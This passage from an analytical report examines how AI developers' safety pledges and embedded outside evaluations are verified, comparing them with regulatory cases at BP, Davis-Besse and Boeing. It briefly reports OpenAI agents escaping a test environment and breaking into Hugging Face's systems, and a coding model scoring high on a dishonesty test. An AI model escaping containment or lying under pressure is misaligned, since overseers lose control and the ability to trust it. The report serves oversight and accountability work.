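- give evaluators the access that senior employees have when they carry out comparable risk assessments, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

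Several signatories lead organisations that do this kind of work, so they would benefit if companies agreed. But their conditions are specific enough that readers can compare them with the actual agreements.

Accenture seems to fail the test on other business, assuming its joint business group with Anthropic counts as significant. Anthropic's direct payments are allowed as long as they do not depend on what Faculty finds. But Faculty would also need assurance that the money would continue after an unwelcome report. A five-year investment plan provides that assurance only if Anthropic cannot abandon it.

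METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions, but its ban on seeing model architecture goes beyond the exceptions in the letter, unless Anthropic's own risk assessors cannot see it either. Transluce meets the conditions on payment and on reaching the board. It falls well short on publication and on access, which it says is not comparable to an employee's. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity two months earlier. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, so it may have accepted poor terms in the hope of better ones.

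The pilots are also short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, had recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. A six-week visit may be long enough to check a one-off deliverable, but it can't show whether a company keeps meeting an ongoing duty.

None of the Forum's conditions requires a company to act on an unfavourable finding. An evaluator could satisfy all five and report that a safeguard does not work, and the company could still release the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Neither Apollo nor Transluce has announced any right to delay a training run or a release. They can complain to people inside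 OpenAI and, within the limits on publication, to the public.

### The case against METR

Some critics doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. One of them is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* describes some of the connections behind such criticism. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano led. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff include former employees of those companies and Anthropic. Some of its donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long interested in AI risk.

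METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It says on its website that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. In August it reported raising $71 million in six months from donors, who also include Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. An organisation with that much money from elsewhere has little financial reason to please a developer.

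The overlap in staff is harder to avoid. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can go wrong, such as when a model pretends to be aligned, and much of that expertise comes from working at AI companies. But people with similar careers can share assumptions even if they are all honest. Embedding several organisations with different backgrounds, as the Forum suggests, would address these shared assumptions better than further financial disclosures from METR would.

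A more serious objection is that METR depends on the companies for evidence. It cannot compel a developer to show it anything, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite it back. It may also get too little time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, but they spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

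A METR report of 5 November shows how much evidence a company can remove from an outside review. Between August and October, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR acknowledged the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

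Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. He also said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. The study began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so it does not show how Anthropic will apply the narrower redaction rules it announced in October.

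METR's conclusion was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But it doesn't prove that METR is willing to embarrass the company, because Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. McCandlish said that many of the conclusions matched his own.

Better evidence comes from METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what METR had thought before the company responded. By contrast, METR disclosed that Anthropic had an opportunity to review and edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final version.

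METR can therefore usefully check a specific claim when the company shows it the relevant records and lets it publish the result. But the critics are right that it can't replace a body with the power to demand those records.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

OpenAI's critics said the November agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what worried staff.

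Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees, and the three then said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. Korbak called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He may have a grievance against his former employer, but he also knows from experience what access evaluators need.

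OpenAI says that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also says that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, but this is true only of binding standards. The Evaluator Forum already had a written standard for the terms of an evaluation, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot.

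OpenAI has not claimed that the pledge is complete. It calls the agreements a first phase and links them to commitments under a White House accord on AI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports those commitments.

 

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September pledge when it announced them. In a two-party register, OpenAI's own entry would therefore be "under way", but Korbak in effect believes the honest entry is "declined".

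Whether the pilot fulfills Altman's pledge depends on what "employee-like" means, because employees differ in what they can see. METR suggested in October that evaluators should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have. The pilot would almost certainly fail that standard, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. But Altman's pledge seems to have had no deadline, so the evidence supports calling it unfulfilled rather than broken. Mowshowitz is firm that the pilot falls short but hopes it will lead to the access Altman promised.

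Neither Altman nor OpenAI appears to have named anyone to decide whether the company has kept the pledge. The board's Safety and Security Committee can hear Transluce's complaints about access, but that is a narrower task, and the committee is part of OpenAI, which made the pledge. California's attorney general did not need OpenAI's permission to sue it in the week of the announcement, but ITPro describes the case as being about loss of control over AI systems, not evaluators' access. Transluce's statement that its own access is not "employee-like" is the closest thing to an outside finding. It covers only Transluce's own pilot, and nobody has asked Transluce to assess the other three.

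## When closed commitments turn out to be incomplete

Even a fully independent body can accept a wrong completion claim. This can happen in four main ways, and each calls for a different check.

| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator never did the work | A worker signs off a job that nobody performed | Looking at the equipment |
| The operator did less than it promised | An audit covers some equipment and leaves out the rest | Comparing the evidence with the original promise, line by line |
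| The operator did the work, but it lapsed | New staff stop following a revised procedure | Checking again later |
| Both parties made the same mistake | Both trust an inspection that cannot detect the fault | New evidence, or a reviewer who questions the acceptance criterion |

FHFA formally closed the cybersecurity finding at Freddie Mac, but the closure proved wrong. The three cases below are larger, but in none of them had both the operator and the regulator formally confirmed the work. They are still useful because official documents record what each operator claimed and how its regulator checked.

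### BP's refinery at Texas City

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 contract workers on 23 March 2005 and injured at least 170 others. BP settled the resulting citations with OSHA, the workplace safety agency, on 22 September. Under the *Settlement Agreement*, the company paid $21,361,500 and promised to hire an outside expert to audit its management of dangerous processes. The audit had to cover subjects including "the adequacy of pressure relief for individual pieces of equipment", and BP had to carry out every feasible recommendation.

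The settlement relied heavily on BP's word. Several citations about a vent stack counted as resolved because BP stated that it had permanently taken the stack out of service. The promises about the audit would count as fulfilled once BP notified OSHA that its experts had finished, even though carrying out their recommendations might take much longer. The agreement would expire after four years or 45 days after BP certified that it had done the work, whichever came first. OSHA could enter the refinery to check, but did not have to before these items counted as resolved.

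OSHA inspected the refinery 17 times in four years, according to its *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection*. It began its comprehensive check on the 2005 promises on 4 May 2009, about 20 weeks before BP's deadline.

On 29 October, five weeks after the deadline, OSHA issued 270 notices of failure to abate, its term for not correcting a cited hazard, and proposed $56.7 million in penalties. In 28 of them, OSHA alleged that BP had not done required studies of pressure relief. The other 242 concerned safety instrumented systems, the automatic controls that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. The outside auditor had recommended an industry standard for these systems in 2006, and OSHA alleged that BP had not implemented it. The $87.43 million total that OSHA announced also included penalties for 439 new alleged violations, which did not concern the 2005 promises.

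BP disagreed. Keith Casey, the refinery's manager, believed the refinery was "in full compliance with the settlement agreement", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA fines BP $87.4 million in Texas City aftermath*. BP (2012) later wrote that it had completed about 660 requirements and recommendations by the deadline, and that it had asked OSHA to clarify its duties on five of them. OSHA traced its 270 notices to two provisions of the settlement. Much the same shortfall could therefore count as two, five or 270 unmet commitments. Even with the five disputed items counted as incomplete, the completion rate for BP's list would have been above 99 percent.

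BP seems to have done part of the work more narrowly than it had promised. A consultant had reported in December 2008 on the refinery's method for studying relief valves, but OSHA alleged in its *Notice of Failure to Abate Alleged Violation* (2009) that BP had not audited pressure relief for the individual pieces of equipment in each unit against good engineering practice.

The two sides also disagreed about good practice. A relief valve opens at a set pressure to protect a vessel, but some pressure is lost in the pipe between the vessel and the valve. OSHA reserved the right to treat any loss above 3 percent as a violation, while BP reserved the right to defend losses of up to 5 percent. If a valve was set to open at 100 pounds per square inch and the pipe lost 4, OSHA could have called it a violation and BP could have defended it. The 2005 promise referred only to "best practices in the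 industry" and gave no figure.

OSHA and BP settled the 270 notices in August 2010. BP paid $50.61 million without admitting that it had broken the earlier agreement. The sum was lower than OSHA had originally proposed because the agency withdrew 29 of the notices, which it had issued in duplicate by mistake.

The new settlement had much stricter checks. BP had to hire independent verifiers, and OSHA could reject BP's choices. The verifiers reported to the agency, the company and the workers' representatives at the same time. They had to check a random 10 percent of the completed pressure-relief evaluations and every case for the most serious hazards. OSHA also kept the right to inspect the work itself.

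BP reports that it met the new terms on schedule in March 2012, and that both the independent experts and OSHA verified the work. But OSHA never formally closed the disputed items under the 2005 terms. The 2010 settlement lists earlier work that BP "maintains" it had completed, wording that does not commit OSHA to the same view.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the operator and the NRC made the same mistake. The reactor vessel's head is a steel lid with nozzles passing through it. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can corrode the steel if it leaks through a cracked nozzle. In 1993, groups representing reactor owners concluded that routine visual inspections would reveal any such corrosion well before it became dangerous, and the NRC agreed that November. The industry also made a long-term commitment to maintain programmes for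 controlling boric acid corrosion.

Workers at another plant, Oconee, found extensive cracking in several nozzles in spring 2001. The NRC then asked the operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, maintained that it could safely run the reactor until a refuelling shutdown the following spring. By the end of November, cracked nozzles had been found in every other American reactor built by the same manufacturer.

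According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the agency began preparing an order to shut the reactor down. After FirstEnergy supplied more information, the NRC let the reactor operate until 16 February 2002, on the condition that the company take temporary precautions and examine every nozzle by a method that could detect cracks below the surface.

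The inspection led workers to the damage on 5 March, partly by luck. A nozzle they had just repaired tipped to one side, so they looked at the metal around it. They found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went through all 6.63 inches of the head's carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel liner remained, and it had held back the reactor's pressure even though it wasn't designed to.

The task force concluded that the NRC had accepted the industry's position without independently verifying several key assumptions, including whether the boric acid programmes worked. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* adds that FirstEnergy had not adequately carried out its own programme, and that the NRC had not adequately reviewed how the industry was keeping its long-term commitments. FirstEnergy had therefore failed in an ongoing duty, and both it and the NRC had overestimated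 how much protection that duty would give even if the company performed it well.

The NRC had some of the evidence it needed. Its resident inspector had seen rust and boric acid on the head during the 2000 refuelling shutdown, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. But the agency and the industry expected leaking water to turn to steam and leave dry crystals that would do little harm. Tests of nozzle leaks had shown that boric acid solution could remove about four inches of steel a year, at leak rates too small for the plants' instruments to measure directly. Some NRC staff knew of these results, but most did not.

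At four inches a year, acid would penetrate the head in about 20 months. The previous refuelling shutdown was in April 2000, 23 months before the cavity was discovered. Inspections at that interval could therefore come too late, although these figures do not establish how fast the cavity actually grew.

In 1993 the NRC accepted the industry's reasoning but did not confirm that Davis-Besse's programme worked, so this was not a formal closure. If the agency had used a two-party register at the time, inspectors might have marked the programme as satisfactory after checking that FirstEnergy had written the procedure and performed the visual inspections. Both parties' entries could have been accurate while acid was corroding the reactor vessel head.

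### Boeing's promises to the FAA

In December 2015, Boeing settled with the FAA over earlier fixes that seemed not to have worked. The agency had opened 13 enforcement cases against Boeing's airliner division, most involving "apparent failures of corrective action". Under the FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015), Boeing paid $12 million and promised to improve its internal audits, paperwork and methods for finding the causes of problems. The FAA could impose up to $24 million more if Boeing broke these promises during the next five years.

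Boeing announced that it had already made, or was making, many of the agreed improvements, according to World Airline News' *Boeing's statement on U.S. Federal Aviation Administration settlement* (2015). The company then had to report annually on its performance under each part of the agreement. The FAA reviewed these reports along with any other relevant information and had to tell Boeing whether it was satisfied.

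On 25 February 2021, after the five years had ended, the FAA announced a further penalty of $5.4 million, or 22.5 percent of the maximum (FAA, 2021). Boeing had missed some of its targets, and some managers had not given enough priority to complying with the agency's rules. The settlement did not allow Boeing to appeal, so the agreement ended with the FAA's finding that the company had not met all its obligations, and the two parties never jointly closed it. The numerical targets are blacked out in the public copy, so readers cannot tell how far Boeing fell short.

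Boeing also agreed to pay $1,217,854 to settle two separate cases, both of which included allegations that managers had pressured or interfered with Boeing employees who carry out certain checks on the FAA's behalf. The parties agreed in the FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2021) that such interference undermines the agency's oversight. When a regulator delegates its checks to the operator's staff, pressure from their managers can affect both the operator's claim that a commitment is complete and the check meant to confirm it.

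Three months later, Boeing agreed to pay at least $17 million over other problems, including sensors that the FAA had not approved for the equipment containing them. The FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021) repeats one sentence of the 2015 text almost word for word. In both, Boeing "has committed and is further committing, with this Agreement, to continue its efforts" to improve compliance. Lawyers may only have reused a standard sentence, and the repetition does not prove that the same fault had returned. But a promise to "continue efforts" has no acceptance criterion, so a company can make it again after any failure.

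The 2015 settlement also dealt with work that was recorded as done but that nobody had done. Boeing's production workers use a physical or electronic stamp to record that a job has reached a certain stage or is complete. The settlement set penalties for repeated false stamps by one employee on the same job, from $18,750 for ten or fewer to $5 million for more than 2,500. Boeing also had to audit its suppliers to find out whether they were accepting unfinished work.

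### What a reopening rule needs

Operators and outside bodies will sometimes close a commitment wrongly, so they need a rule for reopening it. The rule should state what triggers a reopening, who must report the problem, how quickly each party must act and what remains on the public record.

One possible trigger for reopening a closed commitment is a "repeat finding", which Boeing's settlement defines as a problem that would not have occurred if the company had properly carried out a fix the FAA had approved. This covers work that Boeing never did or allowed to lapse, but not a fix that was inadequate from the start, because carrying it out properly would not have prevented the problem. New evidence that the acceptance criterion is unsound should therefore also trigger a reopening. At Davis-Besse, the cracks at Oconee or the corrosion tests could have triggered one.

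The *duty to report* usually falls on the operator, as it did for post-closure notifications at Vogtle. The outside body should have the same duty, because some NRC staff knew of corrosion tests that undermined the case for relying on visual inspections. Operators may also need some protection when they report their own mistakes. For the first two and a half years of the 2015 settlement, the FAA agreed not to fine Boeing for certain false stamps by individual employees, which gave the company time to find and correct the causes. The exemption did not apply if someone with authority had pressured the employee, or if Boeing had failed to apply a fix the FAA had approved.

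Deadlines should depend on how dangerous the hazard is. BP's 2010 settlement set a timetable for hazards whose risk had to be reduced at least a thousandfold. The company had to tell OSHA within 24 hours of confirming such a hazard, start on temporary protection within 72 hours and have it in place within 90 days. If it could not, it had to shut the process down or propose an alternative that OSHA could reject.

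The outside body needs deadlines as well. The FAA had eight weeks to respond to each of Boeing's annual reports, and Boeing had 20 business days to answer any criticism. But if the FAA approved a plan to correct a failure, it could judge the results "at times of its choosing", so a dispute could go unresolved for a long time. The rule should also cover what happens after an agreement expires. BP could have ended the 2005 settlement early by certifying that it had finished, and the agreement would then have ended when OSHA had most reason to check.

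A *visible history* keeps every claim and finding, including those that later proved wrong. For the disputed work at Texas City, it might look like this.

| Date | BP's entry | OSHA's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2005 | Promises the work within four years | Accepts the terms |
| August 2009 | | Warns that promised work is unfinished |
| 21 September 2009 | Asks to clarify its duties and deadlines | |
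| 15 October 2009 | | Denies an amended version of the request |
| Late October 2009 | Claims full compliance | Issues 270 notices |
| 12 August 2010 | Accepts new terms, admits no breach | Withdraws 29 duplicate notices |
| 12 March 2012 | States that it has met the new terms | Verified the work, according to BP |

If the register had shown only the latest status, readers in 2012 would have seen a completed item and no sign of the dispute. The history should also give the reason for each reopening, since falsely claiming that work is complete reflects much worse on the operator than closing an item honestly before new research shows the work was incomplete.

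### The box-ticking objection

One objection to any such register is that people will try to reduce the number of open items instead of the danger. A manager whose superiors want fewer open items has a reason to interpret promises narrowly and to prefer tasks that are easy to document. Under BP's 2010 settlement, the company gave "significant weight" to the settlement's terms and deadlines when it set the refinery manager's pay and bonus, which made this incentive explicit. That was a sensible way to get the manager's attention, but without the independent verifiers it would also have given the manager a reason to declare work finished too early.

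Boeing's settlement partly addressed this problem by setting separate targets for submitting documents on time and for getting them accepted by the FAA at the first attempt. Approvals with conditions did not count towards the second target. Rushing out poor documents would therefore have helped Boeing meet the first target but hurt it on the second. Both targets still measured paperwork, so a company could meet them even if its fix did not work.

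*Effectiveness reviews* address that problem by checking whether the work has had the intended result. Boeing had to review the corrective actions it had taken in response to FAA investigations within a year of introducing them. A review at that point can catch a procedure that staff have stopped following, but Boeing was reviewing its own work. The process at Davis-Besse after 2002 was more independent. NRC staff reviewed 20 assessments by outside organisations and carried out their own inspections. In 2009 the NRC was satisfied that FirstEnergy had corrected the organisational problems behind the incident, but few commitments would justify a seven-year process.

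*Random re-checks* cost less and can measure how often closures are wrong. The cases in this section cannot provide that rate, because regulators investigated them after something had gone wrong. The 13 Boeing cases do not show how many of the company's other fixes worked. Suppose a regulator picked 50 closures at random from a register of 500 and found that three had failed. The best estimate of the failure rate would be 6 percent, although anything from about 1 to 17 percent would be plausible. Repeating the check each year would narrow the range and could show whether pressure to close items was making the results worse.

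Closed commitments should be re-checked by people who did not approve the original closures, and those people need permission to question the acceptance criterion. Someone who repeated the visual inspection at Davis-Besse could have missed the same leak. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page lists 51 recommendations to the agency, and senior managers endorsed all but two. The task force could make these recommendations because its job was to examine the NRC's own methods as well as the operator's work.

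The box-ticking objection is a strong argument against judging an operator by its number of open items, but a weaker one against keeping the register. Without a list of promises, BP could have claimed full compliance in 2009, and outsiders would have had little to check the claim against. A register should publish the number of reopened items and the failure rate from random re-checks alongside the number of closures. Operators may then try to keep the number of reopenings low, so they should not be able to block a reopening when the outside body has evidence that a closure was wrong.

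## How AI developers' safety pledges are checked now

Researchers, campaigners and governments check AI developers' safety pledges to some degree, but none of their checks yet works like the Vogtle register. They usually lack the company's claim that it has kept a pledge, an outside body's finding on whether it has, or both.

| Kind of check | Who says the company kept the pledge | Who confirms it | What the public sees |
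|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own progress page | The company | Nobody | The company's account |
| Score based on public documents | Often nobody, so the scorers look for evidence themselves | Researchers or a panel, without access to the company | Scores, usually with some reasons |
| Watchdog that looks for breaches | The company, if it answers the allegation | Nobody with the power to settle the dispute | The allegation and any reply |
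| Law that makes a company follow its own safety plan | The company | Nobody as a matter of routine, although the authorities can investigate | The plan, and any case the authorities bring |

Embedded evaluators could confirm more than any of these, but their first agreements date only from autumn 2026.

### Scoring companies from public documents

Promises to publish something are the easiest pledges to check, because anyone can look for the document on the company's website. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published such policies by December 2025. Ten of these were among the original 16, so the other six original signatories had apparently published nothing that METR counted.

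Checking most pledges requires more interpretation. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including commitments to test models before release and to protect *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Apple signed in 2024. The White House did not set up a system to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. One passage committed companies to "empowering trust and safety teams". To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The researchers used only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end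 of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. The full research team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3 percent), and the average score was 53.3 percent.

Companies scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public evidence for it, even if they had done the work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and point out that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. For example, OpenAI scored zero on the indicator for a programme to detect threats from insiders, but its safety report of February 2026 mentioned "Insider-Risk programs" among its security measures. The score does not show whether OpenAI started these after 2024 or had them all along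 without describing them in enough detail to earn the point.

The averages can also be misleading. The commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, at 92.2 percent, but half of the companies didn't make models that produce audio or images. Most of the points those companies earned were for a promise that did not apply to them. A register would need a separate "not applicable" entry for these cases.

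The study gives two different average scores for the security of model weights, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. The discrepancy appears to come from Palantir, which has full marks on all three indicators in the detailed table but is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero. Changing those three entries to zero lowers the average for all 16 companies by about six percentage points.

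In a few cases, the researchers could compare a company's claim with what they found. Salesforce said it had encouraged outsiders to report weaknesses by paying people who found security flaws. The researchers gave it no credit because Salesforce had not said the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Meta earned three of the four points for information sharing in other ways. In a two-party register, Salesforce would mark its commitment "complete" and the researchers would mark it "rejected", and a reader would know what evidence might change the researchers' minds.

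Anthropic comes closest to supplying the company's half of such a register, with a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done on each. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, although they note that the page does not establish that Anthropic's actions were sufficient. They also want future commitments to specify what evidence would show completion.

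### Grading companies with a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader assessment twice a year. For the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June on 37 indicators. The indicators include whistleblowing policies, military use of AI and tests for dangerous capabilities. The evidence came from company documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Five of the companies answered the survey, and their answers are the closest the index has to completion claims.

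| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

These grades do not measure how many promises each company has kept. A company that broke some ambitious promises could get a much higher grade than one that promised very little and did all of it. Reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator. Readers can see the evidence and the average grade, but the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

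The institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The index is therefore weakest at showing whether a company that claims to have completed a commitment has done so. It is better at showing when a company has published nothing or changed its position.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long favoured aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the approach penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify, because their customers can add their own safety controls. Both points are reasons to be careful with the grades, which depend on what the reviewers value, but they matter less for factual findings, such as whether a company has published a safety framework.

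### Watching for breaches

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, runs an online dashboard called Watchtower that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's account of three disputed cases, involving OpenAI, Google and xAI. Because the group uses Watchtower to look for failures, the dashboard can't show how often companies keep their promises.

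#### OpenAI's missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required at each level of risk. The Midas Project alleged that this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

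OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it monitored its own staff's use of the model, but not in real time. It concedes that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. However, it argues that its framework did not require these safeguards, which apply only when high cyber capability occurs together with "long-range autonomy", the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it will make the intended meaning more explicit.

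The dispute is therefore mainly about wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was clear, and Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but it published its interpretation in the same document that announced the release. An acceptance criterion offers little protection if the operator can decide what it means after the work is done.

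Even on OpenAI's reading, it is an open question whether the model had long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the model had not shown it in indirect tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI also admits that it has no robust test for this ability. According to its system card, a US government testing centre saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of work on cybersecurity tasks. That does not prove long-range autonomy, especially as OpenAI had not settled on a threshold for it, but an outside body would have had good reason to ask for more evidence before accepting OpenAI's claim.

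The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident undermines any use of OpenAI's February defence of GPT-5.3-Codex for these newer models, but it does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex itself.

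Johnston and others also thought the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the framework, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this and said it was conducting a review. Johnston acknowledged that the definition's wording was open to argument, since it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. Outsiders could not tell whether the condition for the promised halt had been met.

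#### Google's Deep Think update

Google's case depends more on facts. On 12 February 2026, the company upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons at greater length. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* calls this a "major upgrade". 9to5Google (2026) reported that the new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The ordinary Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31.1 percent. In its safety framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

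According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google corrected its first statement, now saying that the upgrade did not technically trigger the framework's requirements, but that it had run extra tests anyway and would share them shortly.

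A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The Midas Project inferred that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this newer model from the start. If so, users had access to a new frontier model for seven days while Google answered questions by pointing to evaluations of the older model.

The inference is plausible but unproven. Gallagher compares a mode designed for long reasoning with the ordinary model, so some of the jump in the score may come from the extra computation, which makes it weaker evidence. Google's internal records would show which model Deep Think used and when the company ran the additional tests. The wording of Google's promise is also in dispute, since the company apparently did not regard the improvement as enough to trigger it. An outside body would need the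 records before it could sensibly consider that dispute.

#### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025 required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50 percent before release on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie (xAI, 2025). Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9 percent for a new programming model the company was releasing.

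xAI explained that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". The same document says that the model can be used for general chat, and gives this as the reason for running most of the same evaluations as on xAI's main model. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for a model that can act on its own than for a chatbot.

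Both sides accept the figure of 71.9 percent, which xAI published, but they disagree about whether the threshold applied to this model. The framework's sentence on the threshold refers to "system deployment" and does not distinguish programming models from others, so the critics' reading is better. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the release violated the policy, and credited another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, with noticing it. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI did not directly acknowledge a breach.

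xAI's rule is far more precise than most AI safety pledges, which is why outsiders could find the apparent breach from two public documents. But precision did not make the rule demanding. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a rate of 49 percent, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", evidently a slip.) On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a result near 50 percent by about three points in either direction, so a pass at 49 percent says little about whether the model's true rate is below the limit.

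In all three cases, the company decided whether it had kept its promise. Critics could publish their objections, but they couldn't inspect the companies' records or delay a release. The critics are also less independent of one another than they may seem. Calvin, who criticised OpenAI in February and July, works for Encode, whose founder sat on the Future of Life Institute's review panel. Each critic may still be right, but these connections make their agreement weaker evidence.

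### Anthropic's change of promise

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise that if a model reached certain capabilities, it would put specified safeguards in place or pause. In February 2026, the company released version 3.0, which dropped the core commitment to pause if it could not meet the safety thresholds. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

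Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". If Anthropic stopped and less careful companies continued, the pause might hurt Anthropic badly without making the world much safer. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and outsiders had reason to value the promise mainly because it would bind the company when keeping it put it at a disadvantage.

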